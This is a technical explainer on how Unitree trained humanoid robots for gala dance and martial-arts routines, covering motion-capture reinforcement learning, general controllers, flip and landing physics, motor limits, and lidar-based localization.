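Very little is public about the training for the 2025 dance, but the available reports are consistent with recording, retargeting and reinforcement learning. Zhao reported that Unitree designed the movements around the dance and used AI training to have the robots perform them. Yang credits reinforcement learning, and CyberGuy's *Humanoid robots bust dance moves alongside humans* describes data from real dancers. On 9 January 2025, nineteen days before the show, Robotics 24/7 reported that Unitree had retargeted LAFAN1, a public motion-capture collection, to the H1 and the G1, and that the robots could now dance,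 breakdance and do drop kicks.

Unitree hasn't published the reward used in training, the amount of practice, or how often the H1s fell in rehearsal. It also hasn't explained whether one policy ran the whole dance or several ran in sequence. Both Yang and CyberGuy mention whole-body control, which suggests that a single network moved the legs and arms together. But the handkerchief motors were a separate mechanism, and a dance with small steps and a lot of arm movement would look much the same if separate programs had controlled the legs and arms.

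More information is available about the 2026 routine, though there is still no technical paper on the show. Unitree wrote in its press release that the team "fine-tuned pre-trained general control models". Wang told Cheng that capturing the moves and teaching them to the robots was only part of the work, and that matching them to the music and the children took a great deal of time. According to Geopolitechs, Unitree team member Lian Yingying said they sometimes adjusted the timing of a movement to a tenth of a second. At 50 commands a second, a tenth of a second covers five commands.

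Wang also gave a figure of hundreds of millions of training "iterations" in simulation for one of the acrobatic moves, but it means little without a definition of "iteration". If an iteration is a single control step, the total is less than a quarter of what Amadio and Mingo Hoffman ran in about a day on one graphics card. If it is a complete attempt at the move, the total is many times larger than theirs.

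Noetix, whose robots acted in the comedy sketch that night, described its training process in more detail in the same Global Times article. It captured the movements of children of different ages, retargeted them to its small humanoid, and then used reinforcement learning.

### From separate policies to a general controller

In March 2026, Wang described the main software change, which was to replace separate policies for separate moves with one pretrained general controller. Under the old system, a robot might fall if something interrupted it partway through a move. With a single policy trained on many reference motions, it can stop, steady itself and start another move.

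Interruptions were a problem because training on a single kick covers only the positions that occur during that kick, plus whatever small disturbances the engineers add. If an operator cancels the kick while one foot is at chest height, the kick policy has no reference for putting the foot down and standing still. Switching to the policy for the next move doesn't help, because its training started from quite different poses. Engineers can avoid this by ending every move in the same neutral stance and switching policies there, but the routine then pauses after every move. Luo and colleagues criticise existing robot boxing on these grounds, writing that systems that switch between expert models produce unnatural transitions and even stops.

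A general controller is trained on stepping, turning, crouching and recovering as well as kicking. To interrupt a kick, engineers only need to give the same network a different reference motion, such as lowering the leg and standing. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman could repeat motions or join them together on a real G1 without resetting the policy. SONIC adds a program that can generate new reference motions every tenth of a second, or as soon as the user changes the command.

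On the gala stage, general models would have helped most between the tricks. Unitree's press release links them to robots adjusting their positions while performing martial arts, which a fixed recording of one move doesn't allow. The tricks themselves are weaker evidence of a general controller, since a separate policy can learn a backflip. Unitree's wording also suggests a less complete change than Wang's account does. The company refers to "models" in the plural and fine-tuned them, so it may still have used several versions for different parts of the show.

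### One recipe, more data

Research published between the two galas shows how a general controller became practical, which first required reliable tracking. Earlier systems could reproduce impressive moves, but Liao and colleagues point out that several needed separate work for each short clip, such as a hand-tuned set of randomizations or an extra model that corrected the simulator for that motion.

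*BeyondMimic*, an August 2025 paper from researchers at Berkeley and Stanford, uses the same reward and training settings for every movement. Its robots performed jumping spins, sprints and cartwheels, and followed minutes-long references containing many different movements. Some settings that engineers used to adjust by hand come from a formula, such as each joint's stiffness, which depends on the inertia of its motor and gears. With a method like this, adding a move mostly means adding a recording. Whether Unitree used this method or one of its own, that would have been a great help when it had to prepare a few dozen martial arts moves from November to February.

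Luo and colleagues then tested the effect of scaling up the whole process. They trained on 700 hours of motion capture, or more than 100 million frames, and enlarged the network from 1.2 million adjustable values to 42 million. The largest training run used 128 graphics processors for a week. They tested the networks on 7,016 clips, covering 182 kinds of movement, that they had excluded from training. The smallest network successfully followed 98.0 percent of the clips and the largest 99.6 percent, which reduced failures from one in 50 to one in 250. On the real G1, 123 of 124 motions succeeded.

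Luo and colleagues also compared SONIC with a version of BeyondMimic that they had retrained to handle many motions. SONIC succeeded on 98.5 percent of the new clips and BeyondMimic on 82.0 percent. This is quite strong evidence for the value of data, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, as they acknowledge, because BeyondMimic had far less data to learn from.

The July 2026 study by Amadio and Mingo Hoffman is useful because it changes one thing at a time. They trained on 11,151 motions, tested on 1,024 others, and compared each variant with a standard version:

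- Telling the policy how fast each joint should be moving, as well as where it should be, helps. Without the speeds, errors rose by 7 to 15 percent.
- A short memory helps more. When they removed the last ten steps (a fifth of a second) from the policy's input, errors in the position and tilt of the robot's body rose by 38 to 50 percent, and the other errors by 10 to 17 percent. Doubling the memory to 20 steps brought no clear gain.
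- A popular two-stage method adds little. In it, a "teacher" policy first trains with perfect information from the simulator and then guides a "student" that has only the robot's own sensors. Most errors fell by 3 to 8 percent, but one rose by 8 percent, and there were two policies to train instead of one.
- Stiffer joints don't track clearly better, and they strain the motors. On the real robot, the highest torque during a crouch went from 54.5 to 75.2 newton-metres, and the ankles wobbled more.

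None of the study's variants fell in any of the 1,024 test motions, which included walking, dancing, gestures and stretching. So by mid-2026, a small team could train a general controller for movements of roughly this difficulty in about a day. Such a controller could probably handle the yangko's steps and arm movements. But the test set contained little that resembles *WuBOT*, so the study's advice may not apply to somersaults.

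### Why one policy turns cautious

General controllers have struggled with hard moves. *OmniXtreme*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, reports that as researchers add more varied motions, the policy usually becomes conservative and "average" and breaks down on the most difficult ones. Yin and colleagues describe the same averaging in earlier systems that train a simple network to copy a teacher policy. They designed their own system, which follows more than 8,100 motions, to avoid this.

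When one network learns many motions, they interfere with each other during training, because every adjustment that improves one also shifts the commands for the rest. For example, the crouch before a backflip and the crouch before sitting down look nearly the same for a few tenths of a second. But the backflip needs an explosive push, while sitting down needs a gentle descent. The reference motion distinguishes the two, but a small network may not separate them cleanly. If most of the training motions are gentle, the policy tends to make the backflip too gentle as well. In a dance, this kind of error only makes the gestures slightly smaller, but a robot that starts a backflip with 90 percent of the required push lands on its head.

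OmniXtreme avoids the problem by splitting the training into two stages. The researchers first train a separate specialist policy for each motion, so that learning one motion can't interfere with learning another. Then they train a general policy to copy the specialists. They let the general policy control the simulated robot, record the situations it gets into, and train it on what the right specialist would have done in each. Because the situations come from its own attempts, the general policy also learns to recover from its mistakes, which it couldn't learn from perfect performances.

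Copying is easier than reinforcement learning because the policy is given the correct command for each situation. In reinforcement learning it gets only a score, and training has to determine which commands led to that score.

The general policy also produces its commands in an unusual way, called flow matching. During training, the researchers blend the specialist's command a with random noise ε:

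blend = (1 − t) × a + t × ε

At t = 1 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 0 it is the specialist's command. The network learns to predict the difference between the noise and the command, ε − a, from the blend and the robot's situation. On the robot, it starts from noise and subtracts a portion of the predicted difference in each of several small steps to reach a usable command. When two answers conflict, this kind of network can output one of them, whereas an ordinary network tends to output something in between.

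A last stage of reinforcement learning adds small corrections that take account of what real motors can do.

The team tested the result in simulation, with about 60 flips, breakdancing moves and other extreme motions, and compared it with other methods that had the same training data and networks of similar capacity. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Training method | All motions | Extreme motions | Motions not in training |
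|---|---|---|---|
| One policy from scratch | 82.95 | 79.45 | 85.29 |
| Specialists, then an ordinary network | 94.91 | 89.22 | 85.95 |
| OmniXtreme, copying stage only | 97.17 | 95.16 | 89.23 |
| OmniXtreme, complete | 98.54 | 95.64 | 89.54 |

On the extreme motions, OmniXtreme succeeded in 95.6 percent of attempts, compared with 79.5 percent for a single policy trained from scratch. That cuts failures from about one in five to about one in 23. Training specialists first and copying them with an ordinary network accounts for nearly ten of the sixteen percentage points gained. Flow matching adds about six more. The final stage adds only half a point in simulation and helps mainly on real hardware.

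The extreme motions in the test were also in the training data, so the middle column measures how well a policy performs moves it was trained on, which is what matters for a gala. But a success rate of about 95 percent isn't good enough for a live group flip, so a company using such a controller would still want to tune it for the moves in the show.

Researchers have published ways of doing that as well. Yin and colleagues add a small network to their finished policy and train it briefly on the motions the policy can't manage. In *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation*, which appeared four days before the 2026 gala, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) freeze the general controller and train only a small set of corrections on top. They also penalise corrections that take the robot far from its original behaviour, so that learning a new move doesn't spoil the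 old ones. When the reference motion looks badly off balance, they deliberately reduce the reward for following it exactly. This caution makes sense for a robot that somebody is steering remotely, but it would probably weaken a backflip.

Unitree co-wrote *OmniXtreme*. Two of its authors work for the company, including Wang Xingxing (not the first author, Yunshen Wang), and several others belong to a laboratory that Unitree runs jointly with the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In March 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government (2026) promoted the method as a product of the city's research environment. But no published source shows that the gala robots used it. The paper's experiments don't include the show, and Unitree's press release doesn't mention OmniXtreme. The company's phrase about fine-tuning pretrained general models could describe OmniXtreme with some extra tuning,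 but it could equally describe several other methods.

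## Flips, wall steps and landings

A walking robot can correct a mistake at its next step. The H1s in *YangBOT* changed places at a slow walk, so each always had at least one foot on the floor. If a robot leaned too far, it could push back or put its foot down a few centimetres further out. A robot in the middle of a flip has nothing to push against. It has to leave the floor with the right speed and rotation, then stop its fast-moving body without toppling over.

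### From take-off to landing

The push-off starts the body turning and determines how long the robot stays in the air. For a backflip, the robot pushes so that the force from the floor passes slightly in front of its centre of mass, which tips it backwards as it rises.

In the air, the robot's centre of mass follows a fixed arc, and its angular momentum stays the same until it touches something. The robot can still turn faster by pulling in its legs, like a skater pulling in their arms, or more slowly by stretching out. It can therefore adjust the turn a little by stretching out earlier or later, but it can't go higher or change where it will land.

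The main quantities depend on gravity (g = 9.81 m/s²) and on h, the height that the centre of mass rises:

time in the air = 2 × √(2h / g)

landing speed = √(2 × g × h)

The table applies this to a 35-kilogram G1 that jumps 40 centimetres and to one that a launcher throws up two metres. It assumes that the robot takes off and lands at the same height, makes one full turn in the air, and uses its legs to stop evenly while its body sinks 25 centimetres.

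| | Rise of 0.4 m | Rise of 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the air | 0.57 s | 1.28 s |
| Turning speed for one flip | 630° per second | 280° per second |
| Commands during the flight, at 50 a second | 28 | 64 |
| Landing speed | 2.8 m/s | 6.3 m/s |
| Energy of motion at landing | 137 J | 687 J |
| Average force on the legs | 2.6 times body weight | 9 times body weight |
| Time to stop | 0.18 s | 0.08 s |

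The turn is easier in the higher flip, because the robot can rotate less than half as fast and the policy can send more than twice as many commands to adjust the robot's shape. But the landing is much harder. The legs have to absorb five times as much energy, and the policy can send only four commands while they do so. That energy is about three times what a G1 releases when it topples over from standing. Errors in take-off direction also matter more, since an error of two degrees shifts the landing by about 6 centimetres in the low flip and 28 centimetres in the high one.

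(Real turning speeds are somewhat lower than in the table, because a robot starts to turn before its feet leave the floor and can finish turning after they touch down.)

A G1 can realistically rise 40 centimetres without help. heise online's *Record-breaking* describes one jumping 1.4 metres forwards from standing, more than its own height. A body that takes off at 45 degrees rises a quarter of the distance it covers, so a jump of that length would rise 35 centimetres.

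Small differences in take-off can also explain why the robots didn't land together at the start of *WuBOT*, though Xiong attributes this to differences in their balance in mid-air. A robot's time in the air depends on how fast it leaves the floor and how far its legs are stretched when it comes down. A robot that rises 30 centimetres instead of 40 lands 0.08 seconds earlier, or two frames of video at 25 frames a second.

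### What the motors can deliver

A motor can't produce its full torque at every speed. When it spins, it also acts as a generator, producing a voltage that opposes the battery's. The faster it spins, the less voltage is left to drive current through it, so the torque falls.

Many simulations ignore this and cap each joint's torque at a single value. A policy trained in such a simulation may learn a take-off that the real motors can't perform. Wang and colleagues therefore built the speed limit into the last stage of OmniXtreme's training. For the motors that bend the G1's hips and knees, it works like this:

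- Up to 14.5 radians per second, the motor has its full torque, which is 111 newton-metres when it drives the joint and 131 when it brakes or holds it.
- From 14.5 to 22.7 radians per second, the limit is full torque × (22.7 − speed) / 8.2.
- Above 22.7 radians per second, it has no torque at all.

Half the torque is left at 18.6 radians per second, or about three turns a second. Wang and colleagues also subtract a few newton-metres for friction inside the actuator.

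Suppose the robot's thigh and shin are each 30 centimetres long. The distance between hip and ankle then depends only on the knee angle. To leave the floor at 2.8 metres per second with its knees still bent by 60 degrees, the robot has to be opening them at about 19 radians per second. At that speed each knee can produce only about 55 newton-metres of torque, so the robot has to do most of its pushing earlier, while the joints are still turning slowly.

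A robot that needs both more torque and more speed needs a more powerful motor, because changing the gears increases one only by reducing the other. The G1 in these tests had stronger hip joints than the version used for BeyondMimic (111 newton-metres compared with 71), but their top speed was lower by almost exactly the same ratio, so they probably used the same motor with different gearing.

On landing, the weight of the body forces the knees to bend and the motors resist. A braking motor sends electrical power back towards the battery. If too much comes back at once, or the current in the motor gets too high, the robot's protective electronics may cut in and end the move. Wang and colleagues discourage this with a penalty on each knee:

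penalty = 10 × ((braking power − 150) / 500)²

Braking power is torque times joint speed, in watts, and is penalized only above 150 watts. For comparison, perfect tracking adds 5 points per step at this stage of training.

Suppose a knee has to absorb 100 joules. If it brakes at 1,000 watts for a tenth of a second, the penalty is about 29 points on each of five steps, or 145 in total. If it brakes at 500 watts for a fifth of a second, the penalty is 4.9 points on each of ten steps, or 49 in total. Because of the square in the formula, the policy learns to land softly and spread the braking over a longer crouch.

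### The launched somersault

Wang Xingxing told China's state broadcaster that the robots took off from a custom-built device, much as people use equipment for extreme stunts. Geopolitechs translates the term as a launching platform and Deep News as a catapult. With the device's help, the robots rose two to three metres, turned forwards or sideways in the air and landed steadily.

An ordinary G1 couldn't have reached that height with its own legs. Rising two metres requires a take-off speed of 6.3 metres per second. Even with the knees still bent at a right angle, they would have to open at nearly 30 radians per second, and the motors in Wang and colleagues' tests run out of torque well below that speed. The gala robots had stronger motors, but the launcher supplied the height in what Unitree itself calls a "launched aerial flip".

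The two metres used in the example may be slightly too high. If Unitree's figure of three metres refers to the height of a foot 60 centimetres above the centre of mass, the centre of mass rose only about 1.7 metres from its normal standing height. The robot would still land at 5.8 metres per second.

The robot itself controlled its orientation in the air and its landing. The launcher may also have given it some of its spin, but for more than a second the robot had to hold the right shape, then open up at the right moment and get its feet underneath it. Wang named balance control, dynamic response and a stable landing as the hard parts.

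The landing probably pushed the robot close to its hardware limits. Stopping a G1 within 25 centimetres after a two-metre drop means absorbing nearly 10 kilowatts on average. The four motors that bend the hips and knees in Wang and colleagues' G1 can absorb at most 1.9 kilowatts each, or 7.6 together. A deeper crouch would reduce the power to be absorbed, and the shoes, gears and floor take up some of the energy. Even so, a standard G1 might not have managed this landing however well its policy was trained.

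Unitree has since built a robot that can jump about this high unaided. In August 2026, its "Superman" made a standing jump in which its feet cleared a two-metre mark, according to humanoid.guide's (2026) description of the company's video. A fixed camera filmed the jump without a cut. The robot could pull its legs up, so its centre of mass rose less than its feet did. If it tucked its legs by half a metre, its centre of mass rose about 1.5 metres, less than in a two-metre throw from a launcher. Superman is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 45 kilograms and has 20 joints, most of them apparently below the waist. An industry insider told Yicai that such a jump also depends on keeping the battery from overheating.

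### The moves without a launcher

Unitree lists the three single-leg backflips separately from the high somersault, and only the somersault is described as launched. Both translations of Wang's interview mention the backflips and the launcher so close together that it sounds as though the robots used the launcher for the backflips too.

On one leg, the robot has to produce all the force that two legs would otherwise share. To rise 40 centimetres after pushing off over a distance of 25, it needs an average force of about 890 newtons. With a single knee bent at a right angle, that takes around 190 newton-metres of torque, far more than the 111 that Wang and colleagues give for the motor. With two legs it takes 95 per knee, within the limit. A standard G1 on one leg would therefore have to jump lower and turn faster. If it rose 20 centimetres, it would have 0.40 seconds in the air and would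 need to turn at about 890 degrees per second. Swinging the free leg and the arms helps to start the turn.

Unitree's G1 robots could already take off from one leg before the February 2026 gala. TechNode's *Elon Musk shares video of Unitree G1 humanoid robots pulling off backflips* (2025) reports that the six G1s at the December concert did their Webster flip together and landed smoothly. The gala added a backward version and, more importantly, repeated flips. After a single flip, a robot can take a small step to steady itself, but in a series each landing is also the next take-off. A robot that turns five percent too far lands leaning 18 degrees and has to correct that lean during the push that launches the next flip.

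Cheng reports an interview with the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in which Wang described how the wall backflip developed. At first the robot could take only one step on the wall. The team didn't find that challenging enough, so they kept working until the robot could take two steps and jump higher.

The second step is hard because a vertical wall can push the robot upwards only through friction. Friction requires the foot to press against the wall, which also pushes the robot away from it. If the robot arrives at three metres per second and leaves backwards at one, the wall has changed its horizontal velocity by four metres per second. With a coefficient of friction of 1, the two steps together can then add at most four metres per second of upward speed, and gravity reduces this by about one metre per second for every tenth of a second the robot spends on the wall. So the second step has to come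 quickly, and the first has to leave the robot with some speed towards the wall.

If Wang's account is right, the second wall step is stronger evidence of progress than the group backflip at the start of the show. Unitree's robots could do a backflip long before either gala, but the company seems to have developed the second wall step while preparing for the 2026 gala.

The table vault also required the robots to use their arms, which are much weaker than their legs. By Wang and colleagues' figures, a G1's elbow can hold about 32 newton-metres of torque, a quarter of what its knee can. If the robot puts half its weight on one hand, the elbow gives way once it is more than about 19 centimetres from the line along which the weight acts. The arm therefore has to stay fairly straight, and the hand has to land in the right place while the body is moving forwards. The robots also vaulted in a continuous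 sequence, so each landing had to leave them ready for the next run-up.

**The Airflare.** A G1 with its whole weight on one hand can hold its elbow no more than about 9 centimetres from that line. Two of the wrist joints in Wang and colleagues' version are even weaker, and the same calculation gives a limit of only 2.5 centimetres for them. The gala robots had new hands and may have had stronger wrists. Xiong noticed that the robots supported themselves on a wrist bent backwards in a way a person couldn't manage.

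If the robot put each hand down once per turn, seven and a half turns took fifteen placements. With a 99 percent chance of success on each placement, the whole spin would succeed only about 86 percent of the time. According to TechNode's *Humanoid robots take center stage at 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026), MagicLab also claimed a first that evening for its robot's "Thomas 360", though only among humanoids of similar size.

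We don't know how many attempts any of these moves took. In the Global Times article where a Unitree technician listed the moves, Liu Shaoshan, who heads a robotics centre in Shenzhen, said that a controlled setting and repeated tuning can raise a performance's success rate. Unitree said in its March 2025 statement on the G1's side flip, which Wevolver reproduces, that nothing malfunctioned or broke during programming and filming. But a robot can fail a flip without breaking, so we still don't know how often it landed on its feet.

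### OmniXtreme on a real G1

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence because they counted their failures. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence unveiled their system, OmniXtreme, on 6 March 2026, eighteen days after the gala, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026). The team tested one policy on 24 different motions, making 157 attempts on a real G1. An attempt counted as a success if the robot finished without human intervention or a safety shutdown.

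| Skill | Motions | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 7 | 55 | 53 | 96% |
| Martial arts | 3 | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Handsprings | 5 | 35 | 31 | 89% |
| Breakdance | 5 | 22 | 19 | 86% |
| Acrobatics | 4 | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| All | 24 | 157 | 143 | 91% |

(The numbers of successes are calculated from the published percentages.)

The 96 percent success rate for flips is less impressive than it looks, because two of the seven motions in that group are rolls along the floor and a third is an aerial cartwheel, which is done without hands. The others include a Webster flip and a forward crawl followed by a backflip. Wang and colleagues don't give a rate for each motion, so we can't tell how often the backflip worked.

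The acrobatics group includes a handstand walk and quick series of back handsprings. Its 80 percent success rate comes from only fifteen attempts, three of which failed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 96 percent. This makes the order of the groups uncertain. The overall rate of 91 percent is more reliable, and it is good for a single policy that switches between such different moves.

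Most of the failures happened at hard landings, when the protective electronics stopped the robot because the current in a motor got too high, the robot reached a power limit, or the battery's voltage dropped too far. The same motions worked reliably in simulation, so the team concluded that the hardware had reached a limit that the simulator didn't fully model, and that the policy hadn't let the robot lose its balance or stray from the reference motion. The gala robots' energy management system apparently addressed the same problem. Bo (2026) lists it as version 2.0 in *宇树科技:Unitree G1涉及灵巧手、128线3D激光雷达等技术*.

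### What each part of the training adds

Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of OmniXtreme's last training stage the real robot needed. They started with the policy from the copying stage and added three things, one after another:

1. the motors' limits on torque and speed, as described above
2. rougher training conditions, with bouncier floors, steps of up to one centimetre and larger errors in the starting pose. The simulator also let the robot tilt up to 69 degrees away from the reference before it ended an attempt, instead of 46, so the policy could practise recovering from worse positions.
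3. the penalty on hard braking with the knees.

| Training | Flips | Breakdance | Acrobatics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying stage only | Unstable | Unstable | Failed consistently |
| With motor limits | Stable | Unstable | Unstable |
| With motor limits and rougher conditions | Stable | Stable | Failed mainly through power protection |
| With all three | Stable | Stable | Stable |

Adding the motor limits to training was enough for flips. A flip depends on one short, violent push, and a robot whose policy was trained with more torque than its motors can produce will take off too slowly. In breakdancing, the hands and feet touch the floor many times in quick succession, and a contact that comes slightly early or late disrupts the next one. Training under rougher conditions helped reduce this problem. The acrobatic moves still failed after both changes because their landings tripped the robot's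 protection, and they became stable only with the braking penalty.

The table gives the team's judgments rather than counts, and "stable" evidently doesn't mean perfect, since acrobatics succeeded in only 80 percent of attempts with the complete policy. Still, the changes from row to row are large enough to be convincing. This training stage had added only about half a percentage point on the extreme motions in simulation, but on the real robot it turned consistent failure into usual success. A company that wanted to put flips on live television would have had to solve these problems too, whichever training method it used.

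### Flipping along with a person

By July 2026, another group had a G1 copying flips from a person in real time. In *Extreme-RGMT*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) started with a general controller trained on about three hours of recorded movement. They cut the recordings into clips of up to ten seconds and had the controller attempt each clip five times in simulation. They counted a clip as mastered if the controller completed it at least four times. The remaining clips totalled 17 minutes and were mostly fast moves with a lot of time in the air.

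In the second stage, 80 percent of the simulated robots practised those difficult clips. The other 20 percent repeated the mastered ones, and the training penalised the policy for moving differently from before, so that it wouldn't forget how to walk while it learned to flip. Most attempts at hard moves end in a fall, and the policy learns little from each additional one. Ma and colleagues therefore selected the most promising attempts at the hardest moments and used them for a quarter of the data in each update on the difficult moves. They call this method STAR.

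In simulation, Extreme-RGMT and OmniXtreme both completed all of OmniXtreme's own carefully cleaned-up reference motions, and OmniXtreme followed them slightly more closely. On rougher references for the same kinds of moves, Extreme-RGMT completed 91 percent and OmniXtreme 36 percent. Most of the percentages in this second test are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests a small set of motions, but the gap is very wide. OmniXtreme seems to depend heavily on clean references. That matters less for a gala, where engineers have months to clean up each recording.

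On the real G1, the team tried four motions in each category, five times each:

| Test on the real robot | Without STAR | Complete method |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared recordings of flips and kicks | 80% | 90% |
| Flips and kicks copied live from a person | 45% | 85% |
| Ordinary movements copied live, such as walking and crawling | 100% | 100% |

The prepared recordings included a Webster flip and an aerial cartwheel. For the live test, a person wearing motion sensors did moves such as a standing tucked flip and a running side flip, and the robot copied them. The sensors are less accurate than a studio's cameras, and the performer never does a flip exactly the same way twice. Both make the live test harder than a stage routine, in which the reference motion is fixed in advance. The difference between 80 and 90 percent is only two attempts out of twenty, so it could easily be due to chance.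 The rise from 9 successes to 17 in the live test is much less likely to be due to chance.

These tests show that by the summer of 2026, laboratories other than Unitree could make a G1 do single flips. They don't show that those laboratories could have reproduced *WuBOT*, because they don't include wall steps, table vaults, repeated flips from one leg or a launcher. Ma and colleagues found that the policy performs poorly on moves that differ a lot from its training data. It also has no information about where the robot is in the room, so small errors in position and heading add up over a long performance and the robot gradually drifts off course.

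## Running between formations without losing position

An error of half a metre matters little when a robot performs alone, but in *WuBOT* it could put the robot where another was about to land, or in the way of a child with a staff. Each of the 24 G1s therefore needed localization (working out where it was on the stage) and a way to return to its place when it strayed.

### How small errors add up

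A slipped foot, a spin that stops two degrees late or an extra half step on landing leaves the robot slightly out of position for its next move. Errors in direction are especially harmful because their effect grows with distance. A robot that faces three degrees the wrong way and then runs five metres ends up 26 centimetres to one side of its target.

In *Holosoma-Tracker*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this drift on a real G1. The robot performed four routines of 13.5 to 32 seconds, with walking, turning, crouching and squatting but no jumps. When the policy had no information about the robot's position in the room, the robot finished on average 1.15 metres from where it should have been. The average error over each whole routine was about half that, so the drift was still growing at the end. The final error fell to 12 centimetres with positions from a lidar, and to 6 centimetres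 with positions from motion-capture cameras around the room. Four routines is a small sample, but the drop from over a metre to 12 centimetres is too large to attribute to chance.

Their simulator predicted the robot's poses well but not its drift. A team that rehearsed only in simulation could therefore find that the robot drifts more on stage than they expected.

### Laser mapping in 2025

Zhao reported that the H1s in *YangBOT* were already tracking their own positions in 2025, using laser SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping). The software builds a map from the lidar's scans of the surrounding surfaces, then shifts and turns each new scan until it fits the map. This alignment shows where the robot is and which way it faces.

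A robot can keep track of its position much more easily when it walks slowly. Unitree hasn't published the H1s' speed on stage, but suppose it was 0.5 metres per second. A lidar that makes ten scans a second would then move only five centimetres between scans, so each scan would look almost like the last and the software would have little searching to do. At four metres per second, the lidar would move 40 centimetres between scans.

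Zhao doesn't explain how Unitree dealt with the gaps in the stage floor. A foot that catches on an edge can twist the robot or shorten its step, so a robot that only counted its steps would lose its place. The lidar can correct such an error by locating the robot relative to the walls, which stay fixed.

### Why a flip confuses the lidar

A lidar collects its points one after another, and *SUPER ODOMETRY 2.0* (2026) explains that fast movement distorts the combined scan. The Livox lidar that several research teams use on the G1 takes a tenth of a second per scan. In that time, a robot turning on the spot at 30 degrees per second turns three degrees. A G1 doing a backflip that raises its centre of mass 40 centimetres turns about 63 degrees, so the start and end of the scan show different parts of the theatre. If the software treats all the points as if they were measured at the same moment,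 the walls appear bent.

Software can straighten the scan if it has an accurate record of how the lidar turned. That record normally comes from a gyroscope, which measures turning speed. To study how the record can fail, Deschênes, Vannini and colleagues (2026), in *Stretch-ICP*, sent a lidar and motion sensors tumbling down a steep hill 32 times. The equipment turned at up to 18.6 radians (about 1,070 degrees) per second, and the gyroscope reached the top of its range. Above that limit, the readings no longer show how fast the sensor is turning, and the correction adds errors. Gyroscopes with a wider range exist, but their readings are coarser.

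The G1's backflip rotates at about 11 radians per second. That is slower than the fastest tumbles, but more than twice the maximum of 4.7 that Deschênes and colleagues found in three widely used collections of lidar test recordings. Software that works well on those recordings may never have been tested on rotation as fast as a flip.

Impacts and abrupt changes in motion are a bigger problem than speed alone. Deschênes and colleagues call only these motions "aggressive" and exclude a fast, smooth spin, because software can predict it. The landing is therefore probably worse for localization than the flight. In *KILVO*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that even footsteps can disrupt localization. They recorded a G1 walking, turning and running in 15 tests and ran several localization programs on the recordings. LIO-SAM, an established lidar program, failed on eight of them, including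 both running tests, because foot impacts interfered with its matching of successive scans.

*Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking* (2026) describes another weakness of the G1. Its neck has no motor to hold it still, so violent movement shakes the head and its lidar. The researchers compensated by comparing readings from motion sensors in the head and torso. It isn't known whether Unitree stiffened the gala robots' necks.

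If a robot loses track of its position for a moment, the error can persist. The software usually starts its search near the last known position and matches each point to the nearest surface on the map. If it starts too far from the true position, it may match points from one wall to another and settle on a wrong position that fits fairly well.

### The lidar in the 2026 robots

For the kung fu routine, Unitree used a 128-line lidar, which Bo lists among the G1's equipment. It measures along these lines at different angles, so it covers a tall slice of the surroundings in detail. Unitree fitted it in the robot's head and turned it so that it could scan past neighbouring robots.

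The G1 is 45 centimetres wide (Unitree, 2026). If the robots stand in a grid 1.5 metres apart, the eight nearest ones block about a third of a robot's horizontal view, and they keep moving. But they are all the same height, so a beam angled upwards by more than a few degrees clears their heads and can reach the upper parts of the set, which stay still.

Unitree improved its lidar software because the stage layout changed frequently, performers blocked the view and props caused interference, according to a company statement reported in *Unitree showcases 49 humanoid robots performing synchronized martial arts demo* (Tao, 2026). Without the improvements, the software could register a vaulting table added since the previous number as part of a wall in the wrong place.

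### Estimating movement without looking

Unitree's main way of keeping track of position through the flips was to combine lidar with proprioception. Unitree says the system processes the proprioceptive data with AI, then fuses the result with the lidar data. The company hasn't published the method, but other researchers have described similar ones.

While a foot is planted, the changing joint angles in that leg show how the body is moving relative to the floor. This method fails when the foot slips or when both feet leave the floor, as in a flip. In the air, software can still predict the robot's path from its take-off speed. If that speed is wrong by 0.1 metres per second, the predicted position is off by 6 centimetres at the end of a 40-centimetre jump and by 13 centimetres after a two-metre launch.

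A trained network can learn to recognise slips and landings from the sensor readings. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMO*, built one for a humanoid made by AgiBot. Twenty times a second, it estimates how fast the robot is moving and turning from recent readings of the leg and waist joints and a motion sensor in the pelvis. The robot's position then follows from repeated addition:

new position = old position + velocity × time step

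This is also why the position estimate drifts. If every velocity estimate is one centimetre per second too high, the position estimate is off by 60 centimetres after a minute, and the formula cannot correct the error.

On ten real dance recordings, averaging just under a minute, the typical position error was 33 centimetres, compared with 55 for the best of four other methods. The error depended heavily on the training movements. When Han and colleagues trained the network only on simulations of the robot's own walking controllers, the error on the dances was 3.4 metres. It fell to 72 centimetres when they instead had the simulated robot copy people walking, running and turning, and to 33 with the full training, on about 64 hours of movement that included jumps and kicks. Unitree would probably have needed plenty of simulated kung fu to train a good estimator for the gala.

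### Combining the two

The lidar gives positions that don't drift but can fail for a moment, while proprioception keeps working through a flip but drifts. A common way to combine them is a Kalman filter, which weights each source by how reliable it is. In one direction, the basic formula is:

correction = (lidar position − predicted position) × P / (P + R)

P is the square of the prediction's uncertainty and R is the square of the lidar's. Suppose the prediction from proprioception has an uncertainty of 10 centimetres and the lidar 3, and the lidar places the robot 20 centimetres to the left of the prediction. The filter then moves its estimate 18 centimetres to the left. If the lidar's uncertainty rises to 50 centimetres during a flip, the same difference moves the estimate by less than one centimetre.

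Gao and colleagues use a more elaborate filter of this type on the G1, with a camera as well. Over the 15 recordings, which averaged more than three minutes, the final error was 1.5 centimetres. They then repeated a nine-minute recording, removing the camera data after 350 seconds and the lidar data after 500. For the last 54 seconds the program had only data from the legs and motion sensors, and its final error was 33 centimetres, compared with 1.3 centimetres with all the data. Dropping the lidar during a flip should therefore add little error by itself, provided the program starts using it again at the right moment. Their program does so once the shaking from an impact has died down.

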